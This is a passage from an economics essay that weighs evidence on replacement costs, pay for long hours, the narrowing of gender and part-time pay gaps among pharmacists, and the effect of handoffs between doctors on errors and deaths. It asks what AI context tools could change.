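People in the same broad occupation as the person who died gained the most, €224 in the first year. Colleagues in other occupations gained about a third less, and only briefly. Estimated raises were also larger where employment was sparse (€250 against €105 in denser areas), as one would expect if replacements are harder to find there, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm the difference.

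Jäger and colleagues considered other reasons for the raises. If grief or fear of accidents had made people demand more money to stay, more of them should have left, but fewer did. Extra hours are harder to rule out because the records contain little information on overtime. But workers did not shift from part-time to full-time work, and part-timers, who had the most room to work more, got no raise.

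The pattern changed when the person who died was highly skilled. Deaths of managers, and of people in the most skilled occupations, tended to lower the pay of the remaining staff, especially in other occupations, probably because these workers depended on the person they lost. A builder's crew, for example, may be worth less to the firm without the engineer who planned its jobs. This case is closest to the corporate lawyer's. A file of what the engineer knew about each project might have reduced the loss, but it would not have replaced the engineer's judgement. The estimates are uncertain because the records contain fewer such deaths.

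Jäger and colleagues used a model of wage-setting to estimate from the raises and the lower turnover that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of a year's salary. Surveys of firms' recruitment and training costs typically give about one month's pay. The model's estimate also includes the raises that keep the remaining staff and the loss of whatever made the previous employee a particularly good fit.

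Being costly to replace does not guarantee a worker a pay premium. Jäger and colleagues interpret the raises as evidence that replacement costs had let firms pay staff less than the value they produced. A worker can claim a share of her replacement cost only if she can credibly threaten to leave, which depends on her outside option. At least in firms like these, AI that gets newcomers up to speed could therefore save employers a lot of money without lowering workers' pay much.

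These firms are very different from corporate law firms, however. The average worker who died was a 46-year-old man with an apprenticeship who earned about €32,000. The records also cover earnings only up to the ceiling for social security contributions (€66,000 in 2011), so they can't show what happens to the pay of the best-paid professionals. A death is also an extreme case of a handoff, because the firm has to find a permanent replacement without any briefing, whereas a greedy job pays for someone to be there on a particular evening.

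### Does pay rise faster than hours within an occupation?

The Swedish and German evidence concerns being hard to replace. The other half of Goldin's argument, that hourly pay rises with hours, is disputed. In *The Return to Hours Worked within and across Occupations*, Denning, Jacob and colleagues (2021) compared hours and hourly pay among American employees aged 25 to 55, mostly using the 2016 American Community Survey, and found that the relationship depended on which employees they compared.

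| Comparison | Change in hourly pay with 10% more hours |
|---|---|
| All workers, unadjusted | +2.4% |
| Workers in the same occupation, adjusted for age, race, sex and education | −1.2% |
| Occupation averages, unadjusted | +23.5% |
| Occupation averages, adjusted for workers' characteristics | about +20% |
| Occupation averages, also adjusted for the tasks in the job | +9.3% |

The second row implies an hours elasticity of earnings slightly below 1. People who work longer hours than others in their occupation earn no more per hour, and perhaps a little less. Occupations where everybody works long hours, such as senior management, law and medicine, pay far more per hour.

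Part of the result within occupations is a statistical artefact. Researchers calculate hourly pay by dividing earnings by reported hours, so people who overstate their hours appear to work longer and earn less per hour. Denning and colleagues corrected for this in another survey by using the hours the same people reported a year earlier. This turned a slightly negative relationship between hours and hourly pay into an elasticity of earnings with respect to hours of about 1.15, and a different correction gave almost exactly 1. Pay within the average occupation is therefore close to linear in hours.

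They explain the contrast by separating the hours a job is expected to take from the hours a person actually works. Suppose a firm advertises a job at $200,000 that usually takes 55 hours a week. Someone who works 60 hours gets the same salary, and so a lower hourly rate. Someone who can only work 40 must look for another job, which may pay much less per hour. The extra pay for committing to long hours therefore appears when comparing different jobs, not colleagues on the same fixed salary.

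This fits Goldin's model better than it first appears to. In her three-job example, the curve also came from people choosing among jobs, and she found convex pay only in law and about half of business. The dispute is mainly over why long-hours jobs pay so much more. Denning and colleagues leave several explanations open, including that workers in these jobs are hard to substitute for one another, that the jobs need scarce skills, and that employers pay extra because they can't easily see how hard people are working.

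Following individuals over time tests whether long-hours occupations attract more able people. The same person's pay still rose by about 17% for each 10% increase in the average hours of their occupation, almost as much as in the comparison of different people. Fixed talent can't explain that rise, but people often move into long-hours occupations when they have just proved themselves, so the comparison doesn't remove the effect of everything else that changes in a career.

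The findings in *Hours and Wages* (Bick, Blandin and Rogerson, 2022) seem to fit the idea of a premium for very long hours even less well. Among more than half a million American men surveyed between 1995 and 2007, average hourly pay rose with weekly hours up to 50 and then fell. Men who worked 65 hours earned about the same per hour as those who worked 35, and both groups earned about 10 log points less per hour than men who worked 40. The rise and fall also appeared within education groups, industries and occupations.

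More than 60% of the men worked between 40 and 44 hours a week. Bick and colleagues built a model to explain both this concentration and how hourly pay varies with hours worked. They estimate that less productive men are more likely to work part-time and more productive men to work long hours, so a simple comparison makes long hours look better paid than they are. A man who moved from 40 hours to 50 would earn almost 20% less per hour, so the extra ten hours would add almost nothing to his total pay.

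Those estimates measure his current pay in his current job. A young lawyer on a fixed salary may work 70 hours for a chance at partnership, and her hourly pay will look low until she makes partner. The Michigan lawyers earned no premium for long hours five years after graduation but a large one at fifteen years. Bick and colleagues first fitted their model to men aged 50 to 54 because such investments should matter less at that age, and it also matched younger men well. But a pattern that holds for men in general may not hold in the small group of jobs Goldin calls greedy.

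Erosa, Fuster and colleagues (2022), in *Labor Supply and Occupational Choice*, found that hours vary less from worker to worker in occupations where people work longer on average. In their model, people choose occupations based on both what they are good at and how much they value leisure. The paper attributes most of the difference in hours between occupations to taste for leisure. Long-hours occupations may therefore attract the people who mind long hours least, which would give employers little reason to make handoffs easier.

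### How much of the premium handoffs could explain

Nobody has measured the share of the long-hours premium that comes from handoff costs, and several other causes lead to the same pay pattern. Checchi and colleagues model long-hours jobs as a separate type of contract, in which employers base pay on productivity they can only partly observe. Pay in such jobs can rise steeply with effort even if colleagues could take over at no cost. *Part-time hours and wages*, which covers ten European countries, allows for both the cost of coordinating part-timers and their weaker bargaining power. Better records would reduce the coordination cost but would not strengthen part-timers' bargaining power.

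Accumulated skill is another possible explanation. *The Part-Time Penalty* (Frederiksen and Junker-Jensen, 2026) compares part-time and full-time nurses using Danish registers and hospital personnel records. The pay penalty was 14% at the start of nurses' careers and grew by half a percentage point a year, which would bring it to about 24% after twenty years. The growth closely followed nurses' competence levels. A nurse who works fewer hours learns more slowly, and a perfect record of each patient would not change that. The initial 14% is harder to attribute to skill, since the two groups have had little time to diverge.

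For lawyers and MBAs, rough calculations suggest that handoff costs account for less than half of the premium. Among the Michigan lawyers, adjusting for career history cut the elasticity from 1.34 to 1.16, removing slightly over half of its excess over 1. The five O*NET characteristics account for about two-fifths of the difference in gender gaps between business and science. Adjusting for job tasks removes about half of the relationship that Denning and colleagues found between an occupation's hours and its pay. None of these calculations isolates handoffs. Career history includes clients whom a lawyer has come to know, so adjusting for it probably removes some of the handoff cost. What remains also includes talent and the chance of partnership.

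The direct evidence points to a much smaller premium in ordinary jobs. The Swedish estimate of 2% to 3% for workers with few substitutes is probably too low, but the true premium would have to be several times larger to match the pay penalty for part-time lawyers.

The lawyer who halved her hours earned about $39,500, $10,500 less than half her full-time pay. If two-fifths of that shortfall came from handoff costs, removing them would raise her pay by about $4,200 a year. A context tool would raise it by less, because some of the handoff costs come from clients who want to talk only to her.

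## How pharmacists became interchangeable and what happened to their pay

Around 1980, American pharmacists who worked part-time earned about 14 log points less per hour than those who worked full-time, the same penalty as in other occupations. In surveys of pharmacists from 2000 and 2004, the penalty was zero. *A Most Egalitarian Profession* attributes the change to three developments in how pharmacies worked, only one of which was shared records. Pharmacy's usefulness as a precedent for AI depends on how much of the change those records caused.

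### Owners, records and factory-made pills

In the late 1950s, more than three-quarters of pharmacists worked in independent pharmacies, where one owner made most of the decisions. That share fell to 39% by 1979 and 14% by 2009. The share working for chains, supermarkets and other large retailers rose from 13% to 45%, and the share working for hospitals rose from 8% in 1966 to 30%. Self-employment fell from 40% of pharmacists in 1966 to about 5% in 2009.

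The owner of an independent pharmacy kept its profits, so working long hours could earn more than an hourly wage. Women often worked part-time in these shops as the owner's assistants, for much less pay. In a chain, shareholders take the profit and bear the risk, and the pharmacist earns a wage. Prescription counters are no bigger in chains. In both kinds of pharmacy, about 45% of pharmacists are the only pharmacist on duty, and roughly another 40% are one of two. But a chain can send a different employee to the same counter the next day, and nobody's share of the profit depends on which pharmacist is working.

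The second change affected context. An independent pharmacist who had served a family for years might have been the only person who knew everything they took. Shared computer records ended that. Prescription insurance extended the records beyond the shop, because the companies that administer it, called pharmacy benefit managers, let a pharmacist see prescriptions the customer filled elsewhere. According to Goldin and Katz, better records also weakened customers' preference for particular pharmacists, so in this case pharmacists seem to have lost some of the client relationship along with the context.

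Third, drug companies took over making medicines. Pharmacists used to mix many of them by hand, so customers had reason to care who did the mixing. A factory-made tablet is the same whichever pharmacist dispenses it. Training was already fairly uniform because a single national council had specified the curriculum since 1932.

An AI context tool resembles only the second change. It would not affect who owns a law firm or make one client's merger the same as another's.

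### What the pay data show

Goldin and Katz compared about 4,300 pharmacists in the 1970 census with about 7,300 in the American Community Survey of 2009 to 2011 to see the long-run change. For detail on hours and ownership, they used postal surveys from 2000, 2004 and 2009, covering about 5,300 licensed pharmacists in total. They also used the Current Population Survey, a large government survey of households, to compare pharmacists with other workers around 1980 and between 2005 and 2013.

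| | 1970 | 2009–11 |
|---|---|---|
| Women's share of pharmacists | 11% | 56% |
| Women's median full-time pay as a share of men's | 66% | 92% |
| Gap between women and men who worked the same hours | 34 log points | 7 log points |
| Gap between mothers and fathers who worked the same hours | 47 log points | 8 log points |
| Premium for self-employment at the same hours | 16 log points | none |

In 1970, mothers working as pharmacists earned about 63% of what fathers in the profession earned for the same hours. By 2010, they earned about 92%.

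Women still earned less per year in the later surveys, mostly because they worked fewer hours. The annual gap was 27 log points, of which 20 came from shorter weeks, 2 from fewer weeks and slightly under 5 from lower hourly pay. Among pharmacists without children, the annual gap was only 3 log points before adjusting for hours. Owners earned 47 log points more per year than employees with similar characteristics, but only 5 more per hour. Pharmacists who worked 1% more hours earned about 0.87% more, compared with the 1.34% that Goldin found among lawyers. Errors in reported hours probably pull the pharmacists' figure down, and the true elasticity is likely close to 1.

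Interchangeability also reduced the reward for experience. Pharmacists' pay rises with age only about two-thirds as steeply as the typical college graduate's. In 2011, pharmacists had the narrowest spread of pay of any occupation with average earnings above $60,000. Because new pharmacists are close to their peak productivity, the profession treats mothers returning from leave well but offers little extra to people who have spent twenty years improving at the job.

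The evidence is weakest on the part-time penalty. The figure of 14 log points for 1979 to 1981 comes from only 238 pharmacists, men and women together. The same calculation for 2005 to 2013 gives a penalty of about 9 log points, and the sampling error in the earlier figure is larger than the difference. Female pharmacists had no penalty in the later period, compared with about 18 log points for other women paid by the hour, but Goldin and Katz give no separate figure for women around 1980. The later surveys, which asked pharmacists directly for their hourly pay, are precise enough to rule out a penalty of even 2 log points. So the penalty was very small by the 2000s, but it is uncertain how far it had fallen. The census results for mothers and the self-employed are much firmer because they are based on thousands of people.

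The self-employment premium, though, is an imperfect measure of what long hours were worth. In 1970 it also compensated owners for risk and responsibility, and probably for the money they had put into the shop. Competition from chains could have reduced owners' profits without making anyone's hours more flexible.

### Cheaper flexibility or different wishes

The share of women among pharmacists grew fivefold as these gaps closed, so the entry of women may have changed the profession. The model of compensating differentials predicts one set of outcomes if workers' preferences changed and another if flexibility became cheaper to provide. The table compares both sets of predictions with what happened, using part-time work as a rough measure of flexible work.

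| | Influx of workers who want flexibility | Flexibility cheaper to provide | Pharmacy, 1970 to about 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay penalty for flexible work | rises | falls | fell |
| Part-time share of all pharmacists | rises | rises | rose from 9% to about 17% |
| Part-time share of men | falls | rises | rose from about 5% to 8–11% |
| Part-time share of women | falls | rises | fell from 36% to 21–27% |

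The first three rows are consistent with cheaper provision. The figures for men are calculated from the published shares for women and for all pharmacists. They are approximate, partly because the 1970 census recorded hours worked in the previous week, while later surveys recorded usual hours.

The last row does not fit, because a larger share of women should have chosen part-time work if it had become cheaper. One explanation is that the few women who became pharmacists before 1970 wanted short hours more than the many who came later. Weaker demand alone would have lowered both the price of part-time work and the part-time share of all jobs. But the share nearly doubled as the price fell, so employers must also have become willing to offer more part-time jobs at any given price.

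Goldin and Katz doubt that employers reorganised because so many of their staff were women, since the same retail companies, such as Wal-Mart, were expanding across America and elsewhere for reasons that had little to do with pharmacists. Their argument is persuasive for the ownership of pharmacies. There is therefore a fairly strong case that technology, rather than workers' wishes, drove the change, as long as "technology" includes the spread of large retailers.

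### How much the records contributed

Nobody has separated the effect of the records from the effects of chain ownership and factory-made drugs, which spread over the same decades, though the timing of the pay gains gives some indication.

Women's median full-time pay was 66% of men's in 1970, 79% in 1980, 88% in 1990 and 92% in 2010, so half of the gain came by 1980. Yet in their summary of *A Most Egalitarian Profession*, Goldin and Katz write that pharmacy employees became better substitutes for one another "sometime after 1980", since the part-time penalty until then was as large as elsewhere. Ownership had changed a great deal by then. The share of pharmacists in independent pharmacies fell from 69% in 1966 to 39% in 1979, and self-employment fell from 35% to 23% between 1970 and 1980. The decline of the owner-pharmacist explains the first half of the gain better than computerized customer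 records do.

Women's relative pay also rose in other occupations. Goldin and Katz compared pharmacists with all other college graduates, adjusting for hours and self-employment. Between 1970 and 2010, the gap between men and women shrank by about 26 log points in pharmacy and by about 18 among other graduates. Only 8 of the 26 points were specific to pharmacy, and those have to be divided among the three changes. Some of the 18 points could reflect better handoffs in other occupations, but an estimate of the effect of shared records in pharmacy should start from the 8.

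A comparison with other professions suggests that ownership mattered. Optometry is the closest to pharmacy in training, standard products and the move into chain stores. Women went from less than 5% of optometry graduates in the 1960s to more than 60% in the 2000s. But male optometrists gave up ownership more slowly, with 81% self-employed in 1980 and 63% in 2000. The pay gap between men and women in optometry is now among the smallest in the health professions, though somewhat larger than in pharmacy. Dentists and vets also kept more of their own practices. Their gender pay gaps, adjusted for hours and self-employment, were slightly narrower than the pharmacists' gap in 1970 and clearly wider by 2010.

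These comparisons are inconclusive because eye tests and root canals are also less standard than a packet of tablets. Vets reduced their on-call hours in another way, when regional animal hospitals began taking night emergencies.

Spain requires a pharmacist to own each pharmacy, while the United Kingdom does not. If pharmacists in both countries use the same factory-made drugs and similar computers, comparing their part-time pay penalties could help to separate the effect of ownership from other influences more clearly than American data alone. Goldin and Katz mention the different rules but analyse only American pay.

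### Pay during the boom

Pharmacists' pay rose relative to pay in other jobs as their work became more convenient, although greater convenience should attract more applicants and lower a job's relative pay. Male pharmacists earned about 5 log points more than male graduates with similar characteristics in 1970 and 38 more in 2010. Between 1999 and 2013, pharmacists' pay rose relative to pay in 39 of the 40 other health professions that Goldin and Katz could compare. It went from 87% to 118% of optometrists' pay.

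Goldin and Katz attribute the rise to demand. The population was ageing, doctors were prescribing more drugs for chronic diseases, and Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began to cover prescriptions. Pharmacy schools awarded 58% more degrees in 2010 than in 2000, but that was not enough to keep up with demand.

The boom makes it hard to tell what interchangeability does to pay. A tool that makes full-time workers easier to replace could lower their pay, but a shortage of pharmacists would hide the effect. Flexible workers caught up while everyone's pay was growing, and nobody had to take a cut. Learning whether interchangeable workers can keep high pay requires looking at what happened when demand for them weakened.

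### After the boom

Drug Channels (2026), a website on the economics of the drug trade, analysed official wage data and found that retail pharmacies employed 162,000 pharmacists in May 2025, 14% fewer than at the peak in 2017 and 8,200 fewer than a year earlier. The two remaining national drugstore chains have closed nearly 3,000 shops since 2018. Hospitals added 3,000 pharmacists over the same year and now employ 102,000.

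Pharmacists earned about 54% more than the average healthcare practitioner ten years ago and 30% more in 2025, when their average pay was $140,920. If they had kept the earlier lead, it would have been about $167,000. The comparison group includes everyone from pharmacy technicians to surgeons, so a change in its mix of jobs could account for part of the shift. Pharmacists still earn about twice the $69,770 average for all American jobs reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026).

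Pay rose by 2.7% in the year to May 2025, slightly faster than prices, and by 3.2% in retail, where the job losses were. One possible reason pay has held up is that supply has shrunk too. Arya, Bakken and colleagues (2025) suggest in the *2024 National Pharmacist Workforce Study* that the labour market may be short of pharmacists, because fewer people are applying to pharmacy schools, some pharmacists left practice after the pandemic, and others worry about conditions at the chains.

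Being interchangeable could have both hurt and helped pharmacists as they lost their pay lead, and the wage data can't show which effect was larger. A pharmacist whose shop closes has no loyal clients to take to another employer, so she has little to bargain with, but any pharmacy can put her to work at once, which should shorten her job search. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects limited demand in retail because the industry is consolidating and more people are getting their prescriptions online or by post. Those changes would have reduced the number of jobs even if each pharmacist had been hard to replace. The decline in their relative pay does show that the high pay of the 2000s depended on scarcity, as Goldin and Katz's explanation of the boom already implied.

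Retail pharmacists cannot always move easily to better-paid hospital work. Pharmacists' median pay in May 2024 was $149,240 in hospitals, 13% more than the $131,640 in drugstores. But those who want clinical posts may need a residency or fellowship of a year or two, so retail pharmacists can replace one another more easily than they can replace hospital pharmacists.

### Workload and the new part-time gap

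Chain pharmacists had heavier workloads than pharmacists at independents long before the recent closures. In 2004, men in chain pharmacies filled about 165 prescriptions a day, compared with 125 for men who worked at independents without owning them. For women, the figures were 159 and 138. Pharmacists at the independents were also more satisfied with their jobs.

The workload gap between chain and independent pharmacies remains large. In the survey by Arya and colleagues, 73% of full-time pharmacists called their workload high or excessively high, up from 66% in 2014. The share was 91% in chains and 55% in independent pharmacies. The American Pharmacists Association's *Reports serve as agents for change to improve working conditions for pharmacists* describes the large chains as more likely to be short of staff. In the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *Emerging Trends from the 2024 National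 Pharmacy Workforce Study*, one of the survey's researchers said that "chains are the tough spot right now" and that the companies know it.

Critics of interchangeable work fear heavier workloads, but the heavier workloads at chain pharmacies seem to come from how the chains run their shops. Independent pharmacies also sell factory-made drugs and keep computer records, so their pharmacists should be about as easy to replace. The chains have been under pressure from shrinking margins. Better records may have made it easier for them to cut staff, but did not force them to.

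Pharmacists can choose a short week without losing much pay, but many still work awkward hours. About 48% of those in community pharmacies often or consistently work evening shifts, and 60% often or consistently work weekends.

The survey's low response rate is a serious weakness. Only 2.7% of the pharmacists who received it gave a usable response, compared with 34% to 52% in the surveys that Goldin and Katz used. Unhappy pharmacists may have been more likely to reply, which would exaggerate the overall level of complaint. This bias would explain the difference between chains and independents only if unhappy pharmacists were much more likely to reply in one setting than in the other.

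Pay equality between male and female pharmacists seems to have outlasted the boom. In 2024, men and women who worked full time reported almost the same hourly pay, and women's annual salaries averaged 97% of men's. Among all American full-time workers in 2025, women's median weekly pay was 82% of men's, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median weekly earnings were $1,204 in 2025* (2026).

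Part-time pharmacists reported earning $66.51 an hour and full-time pharmacists $70.54, a gap of about 6%. The gap could be a small penalty for short hours, but the figures aren't adjusted for age or type of employer. Part-time work was most common among pharmacists over 60, and women who worked part-time earned $3 an hour more than men who did, so the gap may have more to do with semi-retired men than with mothers. Even if the whole gap were a penalty, it would be less than a third of the 21% that Goldin estimates a half-time lawyer loses.

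## Handoffs between doctors and their effect on hours, pay and patients

A pharmacist who takes over from a colleague mainly needs to know which medicines the customer already takes. A doctor who takes over a patient may also need to know which diagnosis the previous doctor suspected and rejected, how ill the patient looked that morning, and what to do if the fever comes back. Much of this is judgement that is lost unless somebody writes it down, so medicine is a closer parallel to law than pharmacy is. Researchers have also counted the errors and deaths that follow handoffs between doctors, a kind of harm hardly seen in the history of pharmacy.

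### How doctors came to share patients

In traditional private practice, a doctor had to be available whenever a patient needed attention. In the three decades before 2003, American doctors moved into larger organisations, which had enough staff for doctors to cover for one another and systems for handing over patients. In his doctoral thesis, *Bureaucratic flexibility*, Briscoe found that these doctors had more predictable schedules than those in private practice, worked moderate hours and could choose part-time careers. Women and doctors in dual-career couples particularly valued these conditions.

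*full time job phooey*, an article in the trade magazine Physicians Practice, describes a part-time doctor's job at a community clinic in Baltimore. All the clinic's doctors, full-time and part-time, take turns on call, so she covers a weekend about four times a year and the telephone once or twice a month. She works 25 hours a week and earns the corresponding percentage of a full-time salary, as Goldin's model predicts when handoffs don't reduce output. This is only one contract, so it is weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

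During the week, *hospitalists* look after that clinic's hospital patients. Hospitalists are doctors, usually general internists, who specialise in hospital care. According to *Assessment of Care Handoffs Among Hospitalist Physicians and 30-Day Mortality* (Farid, Tsugawa and Jena, 2021), they provide most of the general medical care in American hospitals. They typically work several days in a row and then hand their remaining patients to a colleague. A family doctor whose hospital patients see hospitalists no longer has to fit hospital rounds around a day at the clinic.

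Hospitals can also divide the work so that some jobs need few handoffs. At Johns Hopkins, one hospitalist admits patients and another looks after them from day to day. The programme's director told The Hospitalist, a magazine for the specialty, that the admitting doctor "can be anybody who's competent to do so", because that doctor needn't be there the next day. This allowed the programme to use part-timers, who sign up for individual shifts and, in exchange, tend to work nights and weekends.

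Adding doctors is not enough to let them share patients. Briscoe (2007), in *From Iron Cage to Iron Shield?*, argues from fieldwork with primary care doctors and a survey of medical organisations that professionals lose control of their time when clients are tied to them personally. The organisations he studied weakened the tie by changing what patients expected of their visits, partly standardising the work, and helping doctors share what they knew about patients. Records help only with the last of these. Gittell, in *Physician Work*, also argues that standardised care gives doctors more flexibility because it makes patients easier to hand over.

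Briscoe (2006), in *Temporal flexibility and careers*, used surveys and interviews from 2002 to compare doctors in organisations of different sizes. Doctors in larger organisations had more flexible schedules and careers but less control over the workplace, and many seemed happy with the exchange. However, doctors who want a predictable week may seek out large employers, so the comparison doesn't show how much flexibility a particular doctor would gain by joining one.

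### What patients lose when their doctor changes

In 2003, the body that accredits American residency programmes limited residents (doctors in specialist training) to 80 hours of work a week. *Hours Constraints, Occupational Choice, and Gender* (Wasserman, 2023) explains that many programmes complied by putting residents on call less often and separating day shifts from night shifts. The cap was meant to prevent mistakes by exhausted doctors, but shorter shifts also meant more handoffs, where miscommunication can also cause mistakes.

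Starmer, Spector, Srivastava and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested a standard handoff procedure on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The procedure, I-PASS, is named after the five things each handoff should include: illness severity, a patient summary, an action list, situation awareness with plans for what might go wrong, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor repeats the main points back. Residents attended a two-hour workshop and a one-hour role-playing session, and senior doctors watched their handoffs and gave feedback.

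Each hospital recorded errors for six months, introduced the procedure over the next six, and then recorded errors for another six months at the same time of year as the first period. The study covered 10,740 admissions.

| Events per 100 admissions | Before I-PASS | After I-PASS |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Errors that harmed a patient | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Errors of diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
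| Medication errors | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Harm from treatment without any error | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and harmful errors by 30%, or about one fewer harmful error for every 70 admissions. The changes in the last two rows could be due to chance. Handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods, and residents spent no more time at the computer. If I-PASS caused the improvement, poor handoffs had been causing at least 5.7 errors per 100 admissions, and probably more, because I-PASS is unlikely to have prevented them all.

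The study had no comparison hospitals, so something else that changed over the same months may explain the drop in errors. The rate of unpreventable harm stayed steady, which is some evidence that the later patients were not simply easier to treat. The nurses who collected the data knew which period it came from, but the doctors who decided what counted as an error did not. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, although handoffs improved at all nine. At one of the other three, errors rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, though this may be due to chance.

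Better handoffs don't always produce measurably healthier patients. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) assessed 705 electronic handoffs between orthopaedic doctors. Eighteen months after the I-PASS training, handoffs were still better on eight of nine measures, but rates of readmission, urinary infection and blood clots had not changed significantly. These complications may depend too little on handoffs, or happen too rarely, for an effect to show.

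Deaths are easier to count than errors, but directly comparing death rates between patients who did and didn't change doctors can mislead, because patients who stay longer are both sicker and more likely to change doctors. Farid and colleagues avoided that comparison by using hospitalists' schedules. A patient admitted near the end of a doctor's run of shifts is more likely to get a new doctor than a similar patient admitted at the beginning. Using Medicare patients' stays from 2011 to 2016, they compared 366,287 that began one or two days before the doctor's last day with 231,001 that began six or seven days before it.

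After adjustment for age, illness and other characteristics, 10.6% of patients died within 30 days of leaving hospital, whether or not a handoff was likely. Among the quarter of patients at highest risk, 27.8% died when a handoff was likely and 26.8% when it was not. This gap of one percentage point understates the effect of an actual handoff, because each group included some patients who changed doctors and some who did not. The share of stays involving two hospitalists was 64% higher when a handoff was likely. Because that share cannot exceed 100%, it differed by at most 39 percentage points between the groups. If handoffs caused the whole gap in deaths, and the 64% also holds for the highest-risk patients, a handoff raised these patients' risk of death by at least 2.4 percentage points.

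That estimate for the sickest patients is less reliable than it looks. Most of the gap comes from patients admitted one day before the doctor's last day, of whom 28.5% died. The rate for those admitted two days before was 27.2%, almost the same as for those admitted six days before. Patients in the middle half of the risk range died less often when a handoff was likely (6.4%, against 7.2% when it was not, before any adjustment). This may be because a new doctor can catch something the previous one missed, but it is more likely that patients admitted late in a run of shifts were slightly healthier. If that was also true of the sickest patients, and the adjustment did not fully allow for it, handoffs harmed them more than the estimate suggests.

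Shift changes make handoffs routine in emergency departments. *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department* (Adadja, Mokhtari and colleagues, 2026) covers 21,136 emergency visits that ended in admission at five hospitals in Québec City. In half of them, one emergency doctor handed the patient to another at least once, and almost a third of those patients had three or more handoffs. After adjustment, patients with a handoff were 11% more likely to die in hospital, but the margin of error runs from 6% less likely to 30% more likely. Admissions to intensive care and length of stay did not differ significantly.

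Adadja and colleagues' results are too imprecise to support their conclusion that hospitals should focus on improving other parts of emergency care. The gap that Farid and colleagues found among the sickest patients was a 3.7% higher risk of death, which a study the size of Adadja's could easily miss. Together, the two studies suggest that handoffs add little or nothing to the average patient's risk of death, but may raise the risk for the most seriously ill.

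### How doctors avoid handing over

Error counts miss part of the effect of handoffs, because doctors sometimes change how they work to avoid handing a patient over. Chan's *The Efficiency of Slacking Off* found that emergency doctors accepted fewer new patients towards the end of their shifts. They also spent less time on the patients they did accept, and those patients' care cost more. To get home an hour sooner, doctors were willing to use hospital resources worth about eight times their hourly wage.

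Chan's doctors were protecting their free time, and a perfect record of each patient would not have changed that. But better handoffs might reduce some of the waste, because a doctor who could safely hand over a half-finished case would have less reason to rush it. Chan also estimates that, all things considered, doctors turn away new patients near the end of a shift about as often as they should, since patients accepted late get rushed treatment. He suggests in the Smith School of Business's *How Shiftwork Distorts Patient Care* that overlapping shifts may help.

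Doctors at other hospitals have behaved similarly. *Emergency Department-based Intensive Care Unit Use Peaks Near Emergency Department Shift Turnover* found that doctors in an emergency department with its own small intensive care unit called on the unit most around the shift changes at 7 a.m., 3 p.m. and 11 p.m., although patient arrivals followed a different pattern. They also called on it sooner for patients who arrived just before a change, possibly because they would rather transfer these patients than hand them to the next team. *Impact of Physician Patient Load on Imaging Use in the Emergency Department* found that doctors ordered fewer scans later in their shifts. They may not have wanted to leave a colleague to interpret the results, but they also had more patients by then, and the study could not separate the two explanations.

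The hospital and whoever pays its bills bear these costs. Emergency doctors can go home without taking the pay cut in Goldin's model, so shift work makes treatment more expensive instead of lowering their pay. A profession can therefore have linear pay and still have expensive handoffs.

### How much electronic records achieved

Hospital patients have usually known their doctor for a few days at most, so studies of hospital handoffs mainly measure the effects of losing context, along with some of the previous doctor's unrecorded judgement. On the children's wards, this loss led to at least 5.7 errors per 100 admissions, of which 1.4 harmed a patient. Among the sickest older patients, it may have led to one extra death per 100 stays in which a handoff was likely.

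These studies don't measure the loss of a client relationship. That loss should be largest in primary care, where patients may have seen the same doctor for decades. When a family doctor retires and the practice keeps the files, the successor gets the context but not the patients' trust. If those patients then fared worse than patients whose doctor stayed, the difference would mostly reflect the lost relationship and whatever the old doctor never wrote down. Briscoe's finding that organisations had to change patients' expectations before doctors could share patients suggests that the loss is real, but it doesn't show how large it is.

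Shared records alone did not prevent the loss of context at handoffs. When the I-PASS study began, none of its nine hospitals had a standard handoff programme, though at least seven already had electronic medical records, into which they then built the written form. Errors fell by about a quarter overall once residents had a procedure to follow. Written handoffs at all nine hospitals also included illness severity and plans for what might go wrong significantly more often. These require a doctor's judgment, whereas a computer can copy test results into the note automatically.

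Medication errors made up almost half of all errors and hardly changed. Patients' medicines are among the easiest things to record, so residents may have had little trouble passing on that information. Errors of diagnosis fell by more than a third, and errors in taking a patient's history or examining them fell from 43 to none. Starmer and colleagues introduced all the parts of I-PASS together, though, so the study cannot show whether the form, the training or the spoken repetition caused the improvement.

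Electronic tools seem to work best when they support a procedure that doctors already follow. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* describes a 2016 study by Clarke and colleagues in which a structured electronic tool raised trainees' compliance with the handoff procedure from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. An earlier single-hospital trial by Starmer's team reduced errors from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* reports that the hospital kept using its existing printed template, and only one unit also had a computer tool that drew on patients' records. Unless that unit accounts for an implausibly large share of the improvement, most of the benefit came from training people to hand over in a standard way.

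Graetz (2012), in *The Impact of EHR and Teamwork on Care Transitions and Patient Outcomes*, points out that policymakers promoted electronic records with little evidence of how their benefits depend on the organisation that uses them. Evidence from handoffs suggests they depend on it heavily. A part-time doctor can leave at five only if a colleague is on duty, the patient accepts that colleague, and the two doctors share a way of describing how ill someone is. The electronic record makes the colleague's job easier. AI-written handoff notes could save the outgoing doctor some typing, but the incoming doctor would still have to understand the case well enough to repeat it back.

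### Shorter hours and the choice of specialty

The best evidence of how working time affects doctors' careers comes from the cap on residents' hours. The cap was imposed from outside for reasons unrelated to attracting women, and it cut hours much more in some specialties than in others. Wasserman used records of all American medical graduates from 1993 to 2010 to compare who entered each specialty before and after the cap.

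For every four hours a specialty cut from its working week, the share of women among its new residents rose by 5% to 16%. In a specialty where 20% of entrants were women, that share would rise to between 21% and 23%. The number of men changed little. Surveys of students entering medical school also showed women becoming more interested in the specialties with long hours, although the estimates are imprecise. This suggests that women changed their choices, and that programmes had not simply become keener to admit them.

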